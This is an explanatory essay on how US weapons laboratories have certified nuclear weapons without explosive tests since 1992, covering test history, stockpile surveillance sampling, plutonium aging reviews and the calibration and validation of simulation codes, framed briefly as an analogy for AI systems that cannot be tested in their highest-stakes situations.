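# Certifying Nuclear Weapons Without Explosive Tests, and What It Shows About AI Systems That Cannot Be Tested Where It Matters

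## What nuclear tests established, and why the United States stopped them

Stockpile stewardship is the program by which the United States maintains its nuclear weapons without exploding any of them. The last American nuclear test took place on 23 September 1992. In an annual assessment, the country's weapons laboratories judge whether each type of weapon is still safe and would still work, and whether a nuclear test is needed to find out. National policy forbids them to check their judgments by exploding a weapon. People who build AI systems face a similar problem, since some of the situations in which a system's behavior matters most are too dangerous or too expensive to set up as a test. The weapons laboratories have worked on their version for more than thirty years, but how well they have done is hard to establish without a nuclear test.

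Three laboratories do the work. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear parts of the weapons, and Sandia, which has sites in both states, engineers most of the rest. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separately organized agency inside the Department of Energy, oversees them and runs the program.

A modern thermonuclear weapon has two nuclear stages. The primary works by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, and has a plutonium core called the pit. When the primary explodes, its energy sets off the secondary, which releases much more energy. Other parts control the use, arming and firing of the weapon. A typical weapon has about 6,000 parts, according to the National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations* (2002), and most of them are outside the nuclear stages. Engineers may test those parts fully, as often as they like,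 under any test ban.

The primary and secondary, however, cannot simply be tested piece by piece. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a review by Congress's auditors, explains that the processes inside them depend closely on one another, that a small change in one can have a disproportionate effect on the next, and that everything happens very quickly at extreme temperatures and pressures. Some parts of the nuclear explosive package cannot be tested at all outside a nuclear explosion.

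### What the tests were for

Between July 1945 and September 1992, the United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, 28 of them jointly with the United Kingdom. This official count, from the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2015), excludes the two bombs dropped on Japan. Some tests set off more than one device, so the same report lists 1,149 detonations, 890 of which it classes as weapons-related. Another 100 measured the effects of nuclear explosions on military equipment, and 88 were safety experiments. The rest were the joint British tests, trials of peaceful uses such as excavation, and a few explosions for research on detecting other countries' tests.

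Most of the weapons work went into new designs. The National Academies committee found that only a small fraction of the designs the laboratories tested were identical to those that entered the stockpile. No single design got many tests. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, by three Livermore scientists (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), makes the fullest public case for continued testing. It puts the usual number of tests per design at fewer than ten over a weapon's development and whole service life. Testing every temperature, storage history and delivery condition that the military had specified would have cost too much, so the designers tested the conditions they expected to be worst and calculated the rest.

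Designers usually predicted the yield (the energy released) of a new device correctly the first time they fired it, and some people outside the laboratories took this as proof that the weapons were reliable. Miller and colleagues called this inference misleading because designers left themselves plenty of room for error in the first test. The disappointments came later, when they trimmed the device to fit its missile, added safety features or tried it at the extremes of heat and cold. The same reasoning applies well beyond weapons, since successful predictions made mostly with plenty of room for error are weak evidence of how well predictions will hold when there is less.

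Tests also corrected the laboratories' simulation codes, though not very directly, because instruments could capture very little of what happened inside an exploding device. Miller (2025), in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, recalls that scientists could infer gross quantities such as yield, but rarely learned from the data why a device had worked the way it did. They filled in the detail with simulations, whose parameters they often had to adjust separately for each test. GAO adds that only a few tests were meant to address uncertainties in a particular part of the nuclear package, so most of the archived data that the laboratories now depend on came from tests conducted for other purposes.

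Testing also built the designers' judgment, a benefit that is harder to quantify. In 1987 Miller and colleagues described weapon design as largely an empirical science, in which assessments rested mainly on scientific judgment that came from years of committing to predictions and then seeing the results. Senior designers reviewed the predictions of junior ones. Most faults found in deployed weapons never led to a nuclear test, because people with that experience could judge whether a change mattered.

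### The faults that tests exposed

Miller and colleagues told Congress that one-third of the weapon designs that entered the stockpile after 1958 needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve a problem. In three-quarters of those cases, a nuclear test had revealed the problem. Their table lists fifteen systems, out of 41 designs from the two laboratories. They wrote that in each case the experts had believed the weapon was reliable and adequately tested when it entered service.

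The W52, a warhead for an Army missile, is the most relevant case for stewardship. After two accidental explosions killed six people at Los Alamos in 1959, the laboratory decided to replace the warhead's conventional explosive with a different type. The United States and the Soviet Union had paused testing from 1958 to 1961, so the designers checked the change with non-nuclear experiments and computer calculations. They were confident enough in the result that they did not hurry to test the warhead when the pause ended. It entered the stockpile in April 1962. When Los Alamos later tested one, it produced only a fraction of its expected yield, too little for military use. A redesigned version passed its test within three months.

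The W80, a later cruise missile warhead, makes it harder to attribute that to the computers of 1960. It was ready for deployment, after successful nuclear tests and extensive non-nuclear tests that included cold conditions, when the designers fired one at the lowest temperature it would have to withstand. The primary produced a small fraction of its expected yield, and the secondary did not work. According to Miller and colleagues, the non-nuclear evidence had shown no sign of trouble, and without the nuclear test the designers would have judged the weapon sound.

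The fifteen cases are not independent, though. Seven of the listed systems shared one fault, an unexpected sensitivity to the radioactive aging of their materials, which was discovered when aged weapons of two types gave about half the yield their designers expected. Because a single mistaken belief accounts for all seven, designers made fewer separate mistakes than there were cases. But one mistake could affect several types of weapon, since weapons that share a technology also share whatever its designers misunderstood.

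Livermore produced the opposing case in the same year. Six members of Congress had asked the laboratory to let one of its physicists, Ray Kidder, study whether past faults showed that tests were needed. The director agreed, and arranged for Miller's report as well. In *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987), Kidder concluded that the problems with 14 often-cited designs had "little if any relevance" to the stockpile at the time, and that the stockpile deserved a high degree of confidence. In *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, a reply to another defender of testing, Kidder wrote that three of the designs, including the W52, had entered service without adequate testing. For three more, including the W68 submarine missile warhead, no nuclear test had been needed to find or fix the fault.

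The W68 shows where the two sides disagree. Routine inspection, without a nuclear test, had revealed that the warhead's explosive was decomposing, and the laboratory rebuilt the warheads with a more stable explosive. It then tested a rebuilt unit. The yield was acceptable but lower than predicted, and in 1987 the designers could not explain why. Kidder has the stronger argument on whether the weapon could be repaired without a test. But the test also showed that the people who repaired it did not fully understand what they had made, which they would not otherwise have known.

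Later reviewers largely agreed with Kidder. In *Nuclear Testing* (1995), Drell, Cornwall and colleagues attributed the past faults mainly to "incomplete or inadequate design activities", and the National Academies committee noted that the failures had all appeared within three years of a weapon's entry into the stockpile, an age that every current weapon has long passed. "Inadequate" was a judgment made in hindsight, since the designers of the W80 had thought their work adequate. Still, the record seems to be strong evidence against fielding a new or substantially changed design without a nuclear test, and much weaker evidence that a tested design will fail if left unchanged.

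The laboratories did not routinely take old weapons out of the stockpile and fire them. During the last decade of testing, they fired one stockpile system a year in what they called stockpile confidence tests, but all except two of these tests used newly produced units. The National Academies committee thought "production verification" was a better name, since the tests showed that the factory had built the weapon correctly but not how it would age. Even when testing was legal and routine, no one identified a need to test stockpiled weapons periodically. There were also too few tests to draw statistical conclusions. Well before 1992, confidence in an aging weapon rested on inspection of its parts and on expert opinion.

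This is what Miller means by the remark that "nuclear weapons were never certified by nuclear tests". Certification is the laboratory directors' formal statement that a weapon type meets its military requirements. On Miller's account, it was always an expert judgment to which tests contributed, often not as the most important part. This is a fair correction to the idea that the laboratories once had direct proof and then lost it. But while tests were seldom the whole basis for a certification, they could overturn one, as the W52 and the W80 showed.

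### How testing ended

The United States stopped testing mostly for political reasons. It wanted to discourage other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and with the Cold War over, its armed forces were not asking for new designs that would need testing. Testing had already slowed, from 96 purely American tests in 1962 to six in 1992. On 2 October 1992, nine days after the last test, President George H. W. Bush signed a law that imposed a nine-month moratorium and strict limits on any later tests. President Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993 and 1994, and testing never resumed.

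After testing stopped, the laboratories still had the weapons but could no longer run their most informative experiment. In 1993 the Department of Energy, at the direction of the President and Congress, set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program. Its chief architect was Victor Reis, who then ran the department's weapons programs. The plan was to replace the tests with a better scientific understanding of how the weapons work, which required much faster computers, new experimental facilities and closer inspection of the weapons. The program also had to keep skilled people in a field that no longer offered them new weapons to design or test.

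In 1995, a panel from JASON, a group of independent, mostly academic scientists who advise the US government, assessed whether this could work. Led by the physicist Sidney Drell, the panel reviewed the test history and performance margins of every weapon type due to remain in the stockpile. It found grounds for high confidence in all of them, drawing on about 150 tests of modern weapon types over the previous twenty years. This confidence depended on the government funding the program steadily, keeping the capacity to remake aging parts, widening the margins where it could, and avoiding "improvements" that might compromise the weapons. The panel also worried that many small changes in replaced parts might add up over the longer term.

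The panel also considered a compromise that some in the debate favored, a treaty that would still allow very small nuclear tests, and saw little benefit in it. The smallest explosions would reveal too little about how a complete weapon performs. Tests of up to the equivalent of 500 tons of TNT would help the stockpile only if they continued indefinitely, because the doubts would concern weapons that had not yet been remade. A few years of such tests would improve the theory but would not settle those doubts. Drell's panel therefore judged a complete and permanent ban acceptable, provided that the United States could withdraw if a grave technical problem threatened its supreme national interests.

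The panel's summary is dated 3 August 1995. Eight days later Clinton announced that the United States would negotiate a comprehensive ban, and on 24 September 1996 he signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. The Senate failed to approve it in October 1999. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) recounts that the treaty has 188 signatures but is still not in force, because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it. It also recounts that President Trump has threatened to resume testing. American testing is therefore held back by a policy and a signature, and a president could set aside either.

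One prediction from the old debate remains awkward for everybody. In 1987 Miller and colleagues warned that without tests the judgment of weapon scientists would decay, perhaps within three to five years, and that better computers and experiments could slow the loss but not stop it. By 2025 Miller, who had directed Livermore in the meantime, was defending stewardship against a call to resume testing, on the ground that its tools had given scientists a deeper understanding of the weapons than they ever had before. The change of mind carries some weight, coming from the person who had made the case for testing. But a nuclear test was how designers used to discover that their judgment had failed, and there has not been one since. Confidence has to come from somewhere else, and the laboratories build it in roughly this order:

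1. They take weapons out of the stockpile, inspect and test their parts, and record what has aged or was defective from the start. This is called surveillance.
2. They simulate how a weapon in that condition would perform, with codes that they have checked against the old nuclear tests.
3. They run experiments to supply what the codes lack. These include subcritical experiments, which shock plutonium with explosives but cannot start a self-sustaining chain reaction.
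4. For each critical stage of the explosion they estimate the margin, meaning how far the weapon lies from the point at which it would fail, and compare it with the uncertainty in their own estimates.
5. When parts have to be replaced, they judge whether the refurbished weapon is still close enough to a tested design for the old data to apply.
6. They submit the whole case to other experts for criticism, after which the laboratory directors report whether each weapon type still meets its requirements and whether any problem has arisen that only a nuclear test could resolve.

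## Finding out how the weapons have changed since they were tested

A nuclear test shows how one unit of a design performed, usually soon after the factory built it. A weapon in today's stockpile shares that design, but it may have left the factory with a flaw, its materials have aged, and technicians have replaced some of its parts. They replace short-lived parts on a schedule and others during a life extension program, which refurbishes an existing weapon type so that it can stay in service. Goodwin and Juzaitis (2006), who held senior weapons posts at Livermore and Los Alamos, identify the same problems in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* and call the original design and manufacturing flaws "birth defects".

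Even units without flaws differ slightly from one another. The National Academies committee expected these differences to have small effects because the current designs are robust, but it conceded that nobody can reliably calculate those effects.

The laboratories cannot fire a weapon to learn whether such differences matter, so they inspect the weapons to find the differences. If an old weapon's parts still match those of the units that worked, the old test results should still apply to it. That inference depends on inspectors finding every difference and on designers judging correctly whether each one matters.

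### How surveillance works

Surveillance starts with a random sample of weapons. In the early 2000s, the program took eleven a year from each of nine types, about 100 in all, according to Sandia Lab News' *Stockpile surveillance program overview*. They went to the Pantex Plant near Amarillo, Texas, where technicians took them apart. Inspectors at Los Alamos and the other sites first use methods that leave the parts usable, such as visual checks and imaging of the interior, and then choose a small number of weapons for destructive tests (Coggeshall, *Weapons surveillance*, 2021).

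About eight of every eleven weapons went to a Sandia laboratory at Pantex for more than 400 tests of their nonnuclear systems, some at the hottest and coldest temperatures the weapon must withstand. The other three were used in flight tests. Technicians removed the nuclear material, usually replaced it with instruments, and gave the weapon to the military to drop or launch. Little of a unit carried by a missile survives the landing, so investigators often had only the transmitted data to explain a failure. Each year the program also aimed to destroy and examine one pit and one secondary of each type.

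When a result looks abnormal, an engineer decides whether the problem could affect the weapon's safety or reliability. If it could, the engineer opens a "significant finding investigation" and brings in people who know the weapon. They look for the cause, judge the effect on the stockpile and recommend what to do, and the design group then decides on repairs. For the oldest weapons, it can be hard even to establish what is normal. Sandia Lab News reported that many designers had kept their designs, and the reasons for them, in personal notebooks. After they retired, investigators sometimes had to reconstruct the reasoning.

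Engineers can judge the effect of a defect in the nonnuclear parts fairly directly, by testing many of them and counting the failures. They can't do this for the nuclear stages. The National Academies committee explains that the laboratories have historically rated those stages as 100 percent certain to reach their specified yield, provided that the parts feeding them work within tolerance. A weapon's official reliability figure therefore comes entirely from its nonnuclear parts. It assumes, based on expert judgment, that nothing important has changed in the nuclear stages, and surveillance has to supply the evidence for that judgment.

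### What a sample can miss

Suppose that 10 percent of the weapons of one type have a defect, and inspectors examine 11 weapons chosen at random. Each weapon has a 90 percent chance of being free of the defect. The chance that all 11 are free of it is 0.9 multiplied by itself 11 times:

0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31

So about 31 percent of the time, the inspectors would miss the defect. If they examine another 11 weapons the next year, the chance of missing it in both years falls to 0.9²², or about 10 percent. The program's sample size comes from this calculation and its stated goal of a 90 percent chance of detecting, within two years, any flaw present in at least 10 percent of a weapon type. The National Academies committee says this requires 22 weapons every two years, or 21 for types with fewer than 500 weapons. Coggeshall quotes the same goal two decades later.

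The same formula gives the chance of missing defects of other frequencies:

| Weapons examined | Defect in 1% of weapons | Defect in 10% | Defect in 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 11 (one year) | 90% | 31% | less than 0.1% |
| 22 (two years) | 80% | 10% | less than 0.1% |

A sample of this size is likely to reveal a fault that many weapons share. Aging often causes such faults, because weapons of one type contain the same materials and are of similar age. The sample is likely to miss a fault confined to one bad batch, but missing a rare fault matters less because nearly all the other weapons of that type would still work.

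Flaws in pits can take longer to find. If a flaw affects 10 percent of pits and shows up only when someone cuts one open, then cutting open one pit a year takes 22 years to provide the confidence that the program aims to reach in two years. Imaging the pits from the other sampled weapons shortens that time, but only for flaws that the images can show.

The arithmetic also works only if inspectors can recognize a defect when they see it. No sample size would have exposed the W80's fault, because it lay in how the cold primary behaved when it exploded, which inspectors could not see by examining the parts.

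Missed tests make a sampling plan less likely to catch defects. GAO's *Improvements Needed to DOE's Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Surveillance Program* (1996) found several kinds of tests behind schedule, some by years. The W88, a submarine missile warhead, had undergone 3 of its 12 planned flight tests in four years, because Pantex lacked an approved safety study for taking it apart. Twelve flight tests give a 90 percent chance of catching a defect that is present in about 18 percent of the weapons. For three tests to give the same chance, the defect would have to be in more than half of the weapons. Officials were not worried, because they had tested many new W88s that had never entered the stockpile and the warhead was only a few years old.

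The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made and tested the pits, stopped production in 1989, and pit examinations then fell up to four or five years behind. Officials told GAO that they could generally suspend tests of pits and other long-lived parts for three years before confidence fell to a point of concern, but they could not say how far it had already fallen. Under the program's rules, only a test finding could change a weapon's reliability figure, so the missed tests did not change it.

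The shortage of tests continued after the 1990s. The laboratory directors complained about it in every annual assessment from 2006 to 2010, according to GAO's *NNSA Needs to Improve Guidance on Weapon Limitations* (2012). In 2007, NNSA planned to make more use of computer models that predict how parts will age, but GAO later found that the agency had cut the funding for that program by more than half by 2015.

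### What the inspections have found

From 1958 to 1996 the program tested about 14,000 weapons and recorded about 2,400 findings. In its 1996 review, GAO counted 370 of them as "actionable", meaning that they lowered the weapon's reliability or prompted action. Of these, 118 led to retrofits or major design changes. About 1.3 percent of the tests revealed a failure, a flaw that would have stopped the weapon from working as intended. Although that rate is low for a single weapon, a flaw found in one may be present in every other weapon of its type. *Stockpile surveillance*, a report from the laboratories by Johnson, Keller and colleagues, says that problems had been found in every weapon type due to remain in the stockpile in 2000.

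That count covers only a few years after nuclear testing ended. For the later period, GAO's 2012 review gives a different measure, the number of "limitations", or ways in which a weapon may not meet a military requirement. NNSA listed 52 across the whole stockpile. Thirteen concerned the risk of a nuclear detonation in abnormal conditions such as accidents, seven concerned reliability and six concerned yield.

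Not all of these 52 limitations are defects that developed with age. Some weapons had been heavier than specified since they were built, and the laboratories considered four of the limitations out of date. Military officials said most of the yield shortfalls were negligible. One shortfall, in a single weapon type, could have affected war planning, and the military was compensating for it with more frequent maintenance. So by 2012 the laboratories had certified weapons with known shortcomings, most of which the military was willing to accept.

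Goodwin and Juzaitis were less relaxed about the future. They wrote that history "indicates that we should expect a major stockpile 'surprise' every few years". They listed no past surprises, and they had some reason to stress the point, because they were explaining how a crowded schedule and limited resources had delayed their work. Still, the people responsible for the weapons were telling their sponsors to expect problems that nobody had predicted.

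In 2009 JASON, which had assessed the stockpile in 1995, reviewed the cumulative effect of such changes. *JASON LEP Study* (Lewis, 2009), the unclassified summary, reports that the panel found no evidence that aging and refurbishment together had increased the risk to certification of the deployed warheads. It adds that the military had changed its requirements for some warheads so that they could stay certified, because the original weapons' performance was better understood, not because the weapons had since changed. Those weapons had probably never performed quite as their designers believed, and comparing old parts with new ones would not have revealed this.

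### How plutonium ages

The aging of pits has caused more argument than that of any other part, because replacing them would be slow and expensive. Almost all the pits in the stockpile date from 1978 to 1989, so the oldest are now nearly fifty years old. The country produced almost none for the stockpile in the decades after Rocky Flats stopped making them, apart from 31 that Los Alamos made between 2007 and 2011.

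The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains how plutonium's radioactive decay damages it. About one in 30,000 atoms of plutonium-239 turns into uranium each year, or about one in 600 over fifty years. This change in composition is too small to matter, but the energy of each decay is a concern because it throws an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) one way and the new uranium atom the other, and both knock neighboring atoms out of place. The alpha particle then picks up two electrons and becomes helium gas.

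Scientists worried that the helium might gather in bubbles and weaken the metal. Plutonium can also take several crystal structures, and enough accumulated damage might have changed it from one to another and cracked it. But displaced atoms also move back into place, which undoes some of the damage.

To learn how pits will change as they get much older, researchers make plutonium that ages faster. They mix in some plutonium-238, which decays nearly 300 times as fast as plutonium-239, so a sample accumulates decades of damage and helium in a few years. They then compare its properties with those of new metal.

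Faster decay speeds up the damage but not the healing, so a sample with a hundred years' worth of decays has had much less than a hundred years to recover from them. Researchers can check whether this matters by comparing artificially aged samples with plutonium that has reached the same age naturally, but only up to the age of the oldest existing plutonium.

The metal can also change without the weapon failing. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) defines a pit's lifetime as the time until aging causes an unacceptable loss of margin in a given weapon. The same plutonium can therefore have a longer lifetime in a weapon with more margin. The laboratories can lengthen a pit's life without altering the pit, for example by adjusting the gas that boosts the primary's yield. To estimate a lifetime, they have to measure how the metal's properties change, put the changes into a simulation of the primary,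 and calculate how much margin remains.

### Three reviews of the pits

JASON has reviewed this work three times. In 2006 it estimated that most, but not all, types of primary have "credible minimum lifetimes" of more than a century, as far as plutonium aging is concerned. It found that neither helium nor crystal changes would significantly alter the pits in that time. Because the estimate was a minimum, it did not predict failure at 100 years.

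The second review, in 2019, was a letter of about two pages, which NNSA (2020) forwarded to the Senate. JASON saw no "impending issues for the stockpile", but said the laboratories had not given aging research enough priority over the previous decade. It was also concerned that the simulation codes might not be valid for aged pits. It urged the government to resume making pits "as expeditiously as possible", because rebuilding the facilities and skills would take so long that, even in the best case, the stockpile would by then contain some eighty-year-old pits.

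The letter contained no new estimate of pit lifetimes. In the Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production*, Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the program, objected that the letter "provides no data at all on anything" to support its call for production. JASON had asked for research to determine when aging might degrade a primary unacceptably, and Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland took this to imply that nobody yet knew. His reading is hard to reconcile with confident use of the 2006 figure, although a lower bound can be sound even when the actual lifetime is unknown.

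The third review, dated 25 March 2026, reports that tests before 2010 found no degradation in the properties that matter to weapons, but that some effects of aging began to appear after 2010, both in artificially aged plutonium and in plutonium as old as the stockpile's. In response, NNSA started a ten-year research plan in 2021. JASON judged from the first five years of results that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the observed changes "do not call into question present weapons performance".

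The panel was more guarded about the future. It wrote that reliable prediction needs further experiments, including some on Scorpius, a delayed X-ray machine for subcritical experiments. It also warned against relying on statistical analyses of historical data collected for other purposes. It advised NNSA to establish the capability to make pits, which "may be needed to provide options to mitigate any future aging-related issues".

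The three reviews are fairly easy to reconcile, despite the argument about them. None of them found a problem with the pits as they were at the time. But the evidence about later decades has changed, because the 2006 estimate came before anyone had seen the effects reported after 2010. Those effects may be too small to change the estimate, but readers outside the program cannot tell because the 2026 summary gives no lifetime in years.

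### Whether aging justifies new pits

NNSA plans to make at least 80 pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports that the agency expects to complete the plant between late 2031 and mid-2035 and calls its working estimate of $25 billion a "budgetary placeholder".

Critics say the 2026 summary removes the main reason for the program. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), the physicist Dylan Spaulding said the summary shows that aging poses no risk to the existing stockpile, and argued that the new pits are really for new warheads. Jay Coghlan of Nuclear Watch New Mexico called aging an "excuse" that "doesn't really hold water".

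*Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* (Fretwell, 2026) reports that NNSA does not accept that reading. NNSA's case has long rested on more than the pits' present condition. Its 2020 letter cited continuing uncertainty about how older pits will perform and described a strategy of reusing some pits and replacing others. NNSA has also argued that federal law requires it to reach 80 pits a year.

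The critics are right that the summary reports no present problem, but Spaulding claims more than JASON did. The panel gave assurance only about present performance and still wanted a way to make pits. Its advice also gives NNSA less support than it needs. Saying that a capability "may be needed" is a reason to have it as a precaution, but the summary doesn't endorse a rate of 80 pits a year or any date for reaching it.

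How much pit production the country needs as insurance depends largely on how many weapons it intends to keep. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, traced the target of 80 pits a year to dividing 4,000 pits by 50 years, and pointed out that fewer than 2,000 were deployed. If full production starts in 2035, and we don't count anything Los Alamos makes before then, replacing 2,000 pits would take until 2060. A pit made in 1978 would then be 82 years old, well below the minimum lifetime estimated in 2006 for most types. Replacing 4,000 would take until 2085, when any remaining pit from 1978 would be 107. The case for starting soon is therefore much stronger for the larger stockpile, and it would be stronger for both if newer evidence had shortened the estimated lifetimes.

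The public record does not show whether it has. When the Union of Concerned Scientists requested the unclassified summary under the Freedom of Information Act, NNSA first released it with every line blacked out. NNSA published the summary's text on 7 August 2026 but is still withholding the full report. JASON expects the laboratories to complete new estimates of margin and uncertainty for each weapon type at different pit ages by fiscal year 2030.

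## Building simulation codes and checking them against reality

To estimate how much margin an old pit leaves, designers have to calculate how the primary would explode with that pit inside it. They have to do the same when inspectors find a corroded part or a factory makes a replacement that differs slightly from the original. They use simulation codes for these calculations, and since 1992 they have not been able to correct a code by firing the weapon it simulates.

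A weapons code divides its model of the weapon into many small cells and stores quantities such as density, temperature and pressure for each one. It then calculates how these quantities change over a tiny step of time, using the laws of conservation of mass, momentum and energy and tables of how each material behaves under extreme conditions. The code repeats this calculation for many steps, until the end of the explosion. Designers can then compare the calculated yield and other quantities with those that instruments recorded in the old tests.

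### Why the codes needed knobs

The codes of the testing era could not calculate everything that happens in an explosion. Some processes take place in regions smaller than a cell, and physicists did not understand others well enough to write equations for them. Designers filled the gaps with adjustable factors, which they call knobs. If a code predicted a yield 20 percent above the measured one, for example, a designer could calibrate the code by reducing some factor until the two yields agreed. The factor makes up for whatever the code has left out, but it doesn't identify what is missing.

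Goodwin and Juzaitis call these factors "ad-hoc multipliers". The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a 2009 review of how the laboratories compare margins with uncertainties (QMU), counts four of these factors that were still in use. Designers set them to match important features of nuclear test data and of experiments on similar devices. The review committee called the four collectively "the largest gap in scientific understanding of the nuclear explosive process".

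This approach was reasonable during the testing era. Webster (2012), in *Stockpile Stewardship at Los Alamos*, explains that tuning the codes to test results let designers predict how similar weapons would perform. For a different type of weapon or different conditions, they ran more tests. Those tests were likely to expose a badly set knob eventually. After the moratorium, the error might go unnoticed, even though aging and refurbishment were slowly changing the weapons.

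### Predicting between tests and beyond them

An invented example shows the danger. Suppose that a device's true output is always x², where x is some quantity, but the designers don't know this. Their code assumes a straight line, a + bx, where a and b are knobs they can adjust. They run two tests, at x = 4 and x = 6, and measure outputs of 16 and 36. If they set a to −24 and b to 10, the code matches both tests exactly.

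| x | True output | Code's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −4 | impossible result |
| 4 (tested) | 16 | 16 | none |
| 5 | 25 | 26 | 4% too high |
| 6 (tested) | 36 | 36 | none |
| 8 | 64 | 56 | 12.5% too low |
| 10 | 100 | 76 | 24% too low |

The code's prediction minus the true output equals (x − 4)(6 − x). The error is never more than 1 between the two tests, but it grows quickly outside them. The designers get no warning, because the code fits all their data perfectly. Even if they ran a third test at x = 5, they might blame the 4 percent error on their instruments.

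Interpolation is predicting between known cases, and extrapolation is predicting beyond them. Goodwin and Juzaitis write that the old codes "worked best for limited interpolation between nuclear tests". The W80 passed its earlier tests but failed in the cold, where predicting its performance required extrapolation in temperature.

It is harder to tell which of the two a designer is doing with a real weapon, because the result depends on many quantities. If designers had tested a new weapon in the cold and an old one in warm conditions, they would have covered both ages and both temperatures but never tested an old weapon in the cold.

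The designers in the example could solve this by finding out why the output depends on the square of x, but not by adding more knobs. With that explanation, they could drop both knobs and predict the output at x = 10 correctly, provided no new effect appears before that point. The laboratories have tried to do much the same with their codes by replacing tuned factors with physics they can check separately.

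### Ten million times the computing power

Better physics usually takes more computing. Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl (2016), in *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship*, recall that the planners of 1993 thought they had about ten years before the designers with test experience retired. They wanted computers 10,000 times as fast as the best of the day, or a million times as fast as those that designers routinely used for nuclear calculations. Computers would have to improve about twice as fast each year as Moore's law predicted, and its prediction that speed would double every 18 months was already optimistic. The only way to do this was to split each problem among thousands of processors working at the same time, a technique that was just becoming available.

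The computing program began in 1995 as the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, with a ten-year goal of 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion calculations per second. By 2010, Roadrunner at Los Alamos ran at 1.04 petaflops, about ten times the goal (Dean, 2010, *Computational Science and Innovation*). Livermore's Sequoia was running at 17 petaflops by 2016. El Capitan, a later Livermore machine, led the world ranking until June 2026, when China's LineShine displaced it (Kovac, 2026, *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*). In November, El Capitan ranked second to LineShine, which ran at 2.198 exaflops, or 2,198 petaflops (Xinhua, 2026, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*). Miller estimates that the supercomputers have become about ten million times more powerful over thirty years.

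A ten million-fold increase in computing power improves a simulation less than one might expect. A two-dimensional simulation with 1,000 cells along each side has a million cells. Adding a third dimension of the same size raises the total to a billion and takes 1,000 times as much computing, which leaves a factor of 10,000 for smaller cells. Making each cell ten times narrower in every direction requires 1,000 times as many cells, and the code generally has to take time steps a tenth as long, so this uses up the remaining factor of 10,000. No computing power is left for better physics inside each cell.

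Modeling in three dimensions was still worthwhile because a two-dimensional code assumes some symmetry in the weapon, so it can't properly represent a crack or a worn joint that sits in one place. The 2009 committee singled out turbulence, which affects how materials mix, as something codes must model in three dimensions. Miller adds that today's simulations include physics that designers always knew was important but earlier computers couldn't handle, as well as engineering details of how a factory builds the device and attaches it to the rest of the weapon.

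The laboratories have also begun to use machine learning. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) said in its annual report that El Capitan would run two- and three-dimensional simulations together with large machine-learning tools the laboratory had developed for stewardship and other security work. In 2026 AFCEA, a trade association, reported that Livermore was using artificial intelligence in its work on the nuclear deterrent. A machine-learning model trained on a code's output can replace the code when designers need thousands of quick runs. But the model reproduces the code's errors, and because it is itself a fit to data, it may also extrapolate badly.

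### Verification and validation

A faster computer can run a code in more detail, but the answer can still be wrong, so the laboratories need other ways to test the code's accuracy. Verification checks that the code solves its equations correctly. Programmers run the code on simple problems whose exact answers they know, or they repeat one calculation with smaller and smaller cells. Suppose that a code gives a result of 88 with coarse cells, 94 when the cell width is halved, and 97 when it is halved again. The changes are 6 and then 3. If the changes keep halving, the result will approach 100, so the finest of the three runs is about 3 too low. This error comes only from the size of the cells, not from the physics in the code.

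The 2009 National Academies committee found that the laboratories did not estimate such errors in practice. They also had no method for working out how much uncertainty the errors added to the final result.

Validation checks the code's predictions against real-world measurements. Designers need both laboratory experiments, which can measure one process in detail, and data from the old nuclear tests, which covered a complete nuclear explosion but gave little detail. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) describes using data from the National Ignition Facility, its giant laser, to validate three-dimensional weapons codes and investigate questions left over from the underground tests. A later National Academies review noted that scientists also use the weapons codes to design the laser's fusion capsules. Experiments with those capsules therefore test the codes as well.

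An archived test is a weaker check than a new one, because everyone already knows the result. According to the 2009 committee, the laboratories estimated the overall error in their codes' physics by simulating past tests. They set the codes' adjustable parameters to values that they judged reasonable and that best fit a chosen set of data. A test used to set those parameters cannot independently confirm that the code is right.

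### Errors that cancel

Sandia National Laboratories says one goal of its verification and validation program is to "get the right answer for the right reason". A code can produce the right answer for the wrong reason when it contains errors that offset each other.

Suppose a device produces 100 units of energy and loses 20, which leaves an output of 80. A faulty code calculates that it produces 110 and loses 30. The code also gets 80, so it passes the test. Now suppose aging doubles the losses. The true output falls to 100 − 40 = 60, but the code predicts 110 − 60 = 50. Its prediction is now 17 percent too low, even though it matched the earlier test exactly.

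Correcting only one of the errors can make the code look worse. If physicists correct the losses but leave the production at 110, the code predicts 90 for a test that gave 80. Anyone who judged by that result alone would reject the correction, even though it improved the code.

The 2009 committee thought that designers at the laboratories might blame a mismatch between simulation and reality on the wrong cause. The laboratories did not separately estimate the errors from cell size, programming mistakes and crude models of processes smaller than a cell, so these errors were mixed up with errors in the physics. The committee warned that this could lead to false conclusions about important physics and to expensive wasted work.

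Physicists have met the same problem in unclassified work. *Nuclear Data Needs and Capabilities for Applications* (Bernstein, Brown and colleagues, 2015) highlights compensating errors in calculations for Jezebel, a plutonium assembly that physicists use to benchmark their data and codes. The best protection against such errors is to measure the intermediate quantities as well as the final one. In the invented example, one measurement of the losses would have exposed both errors.

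### The energy that did not add up

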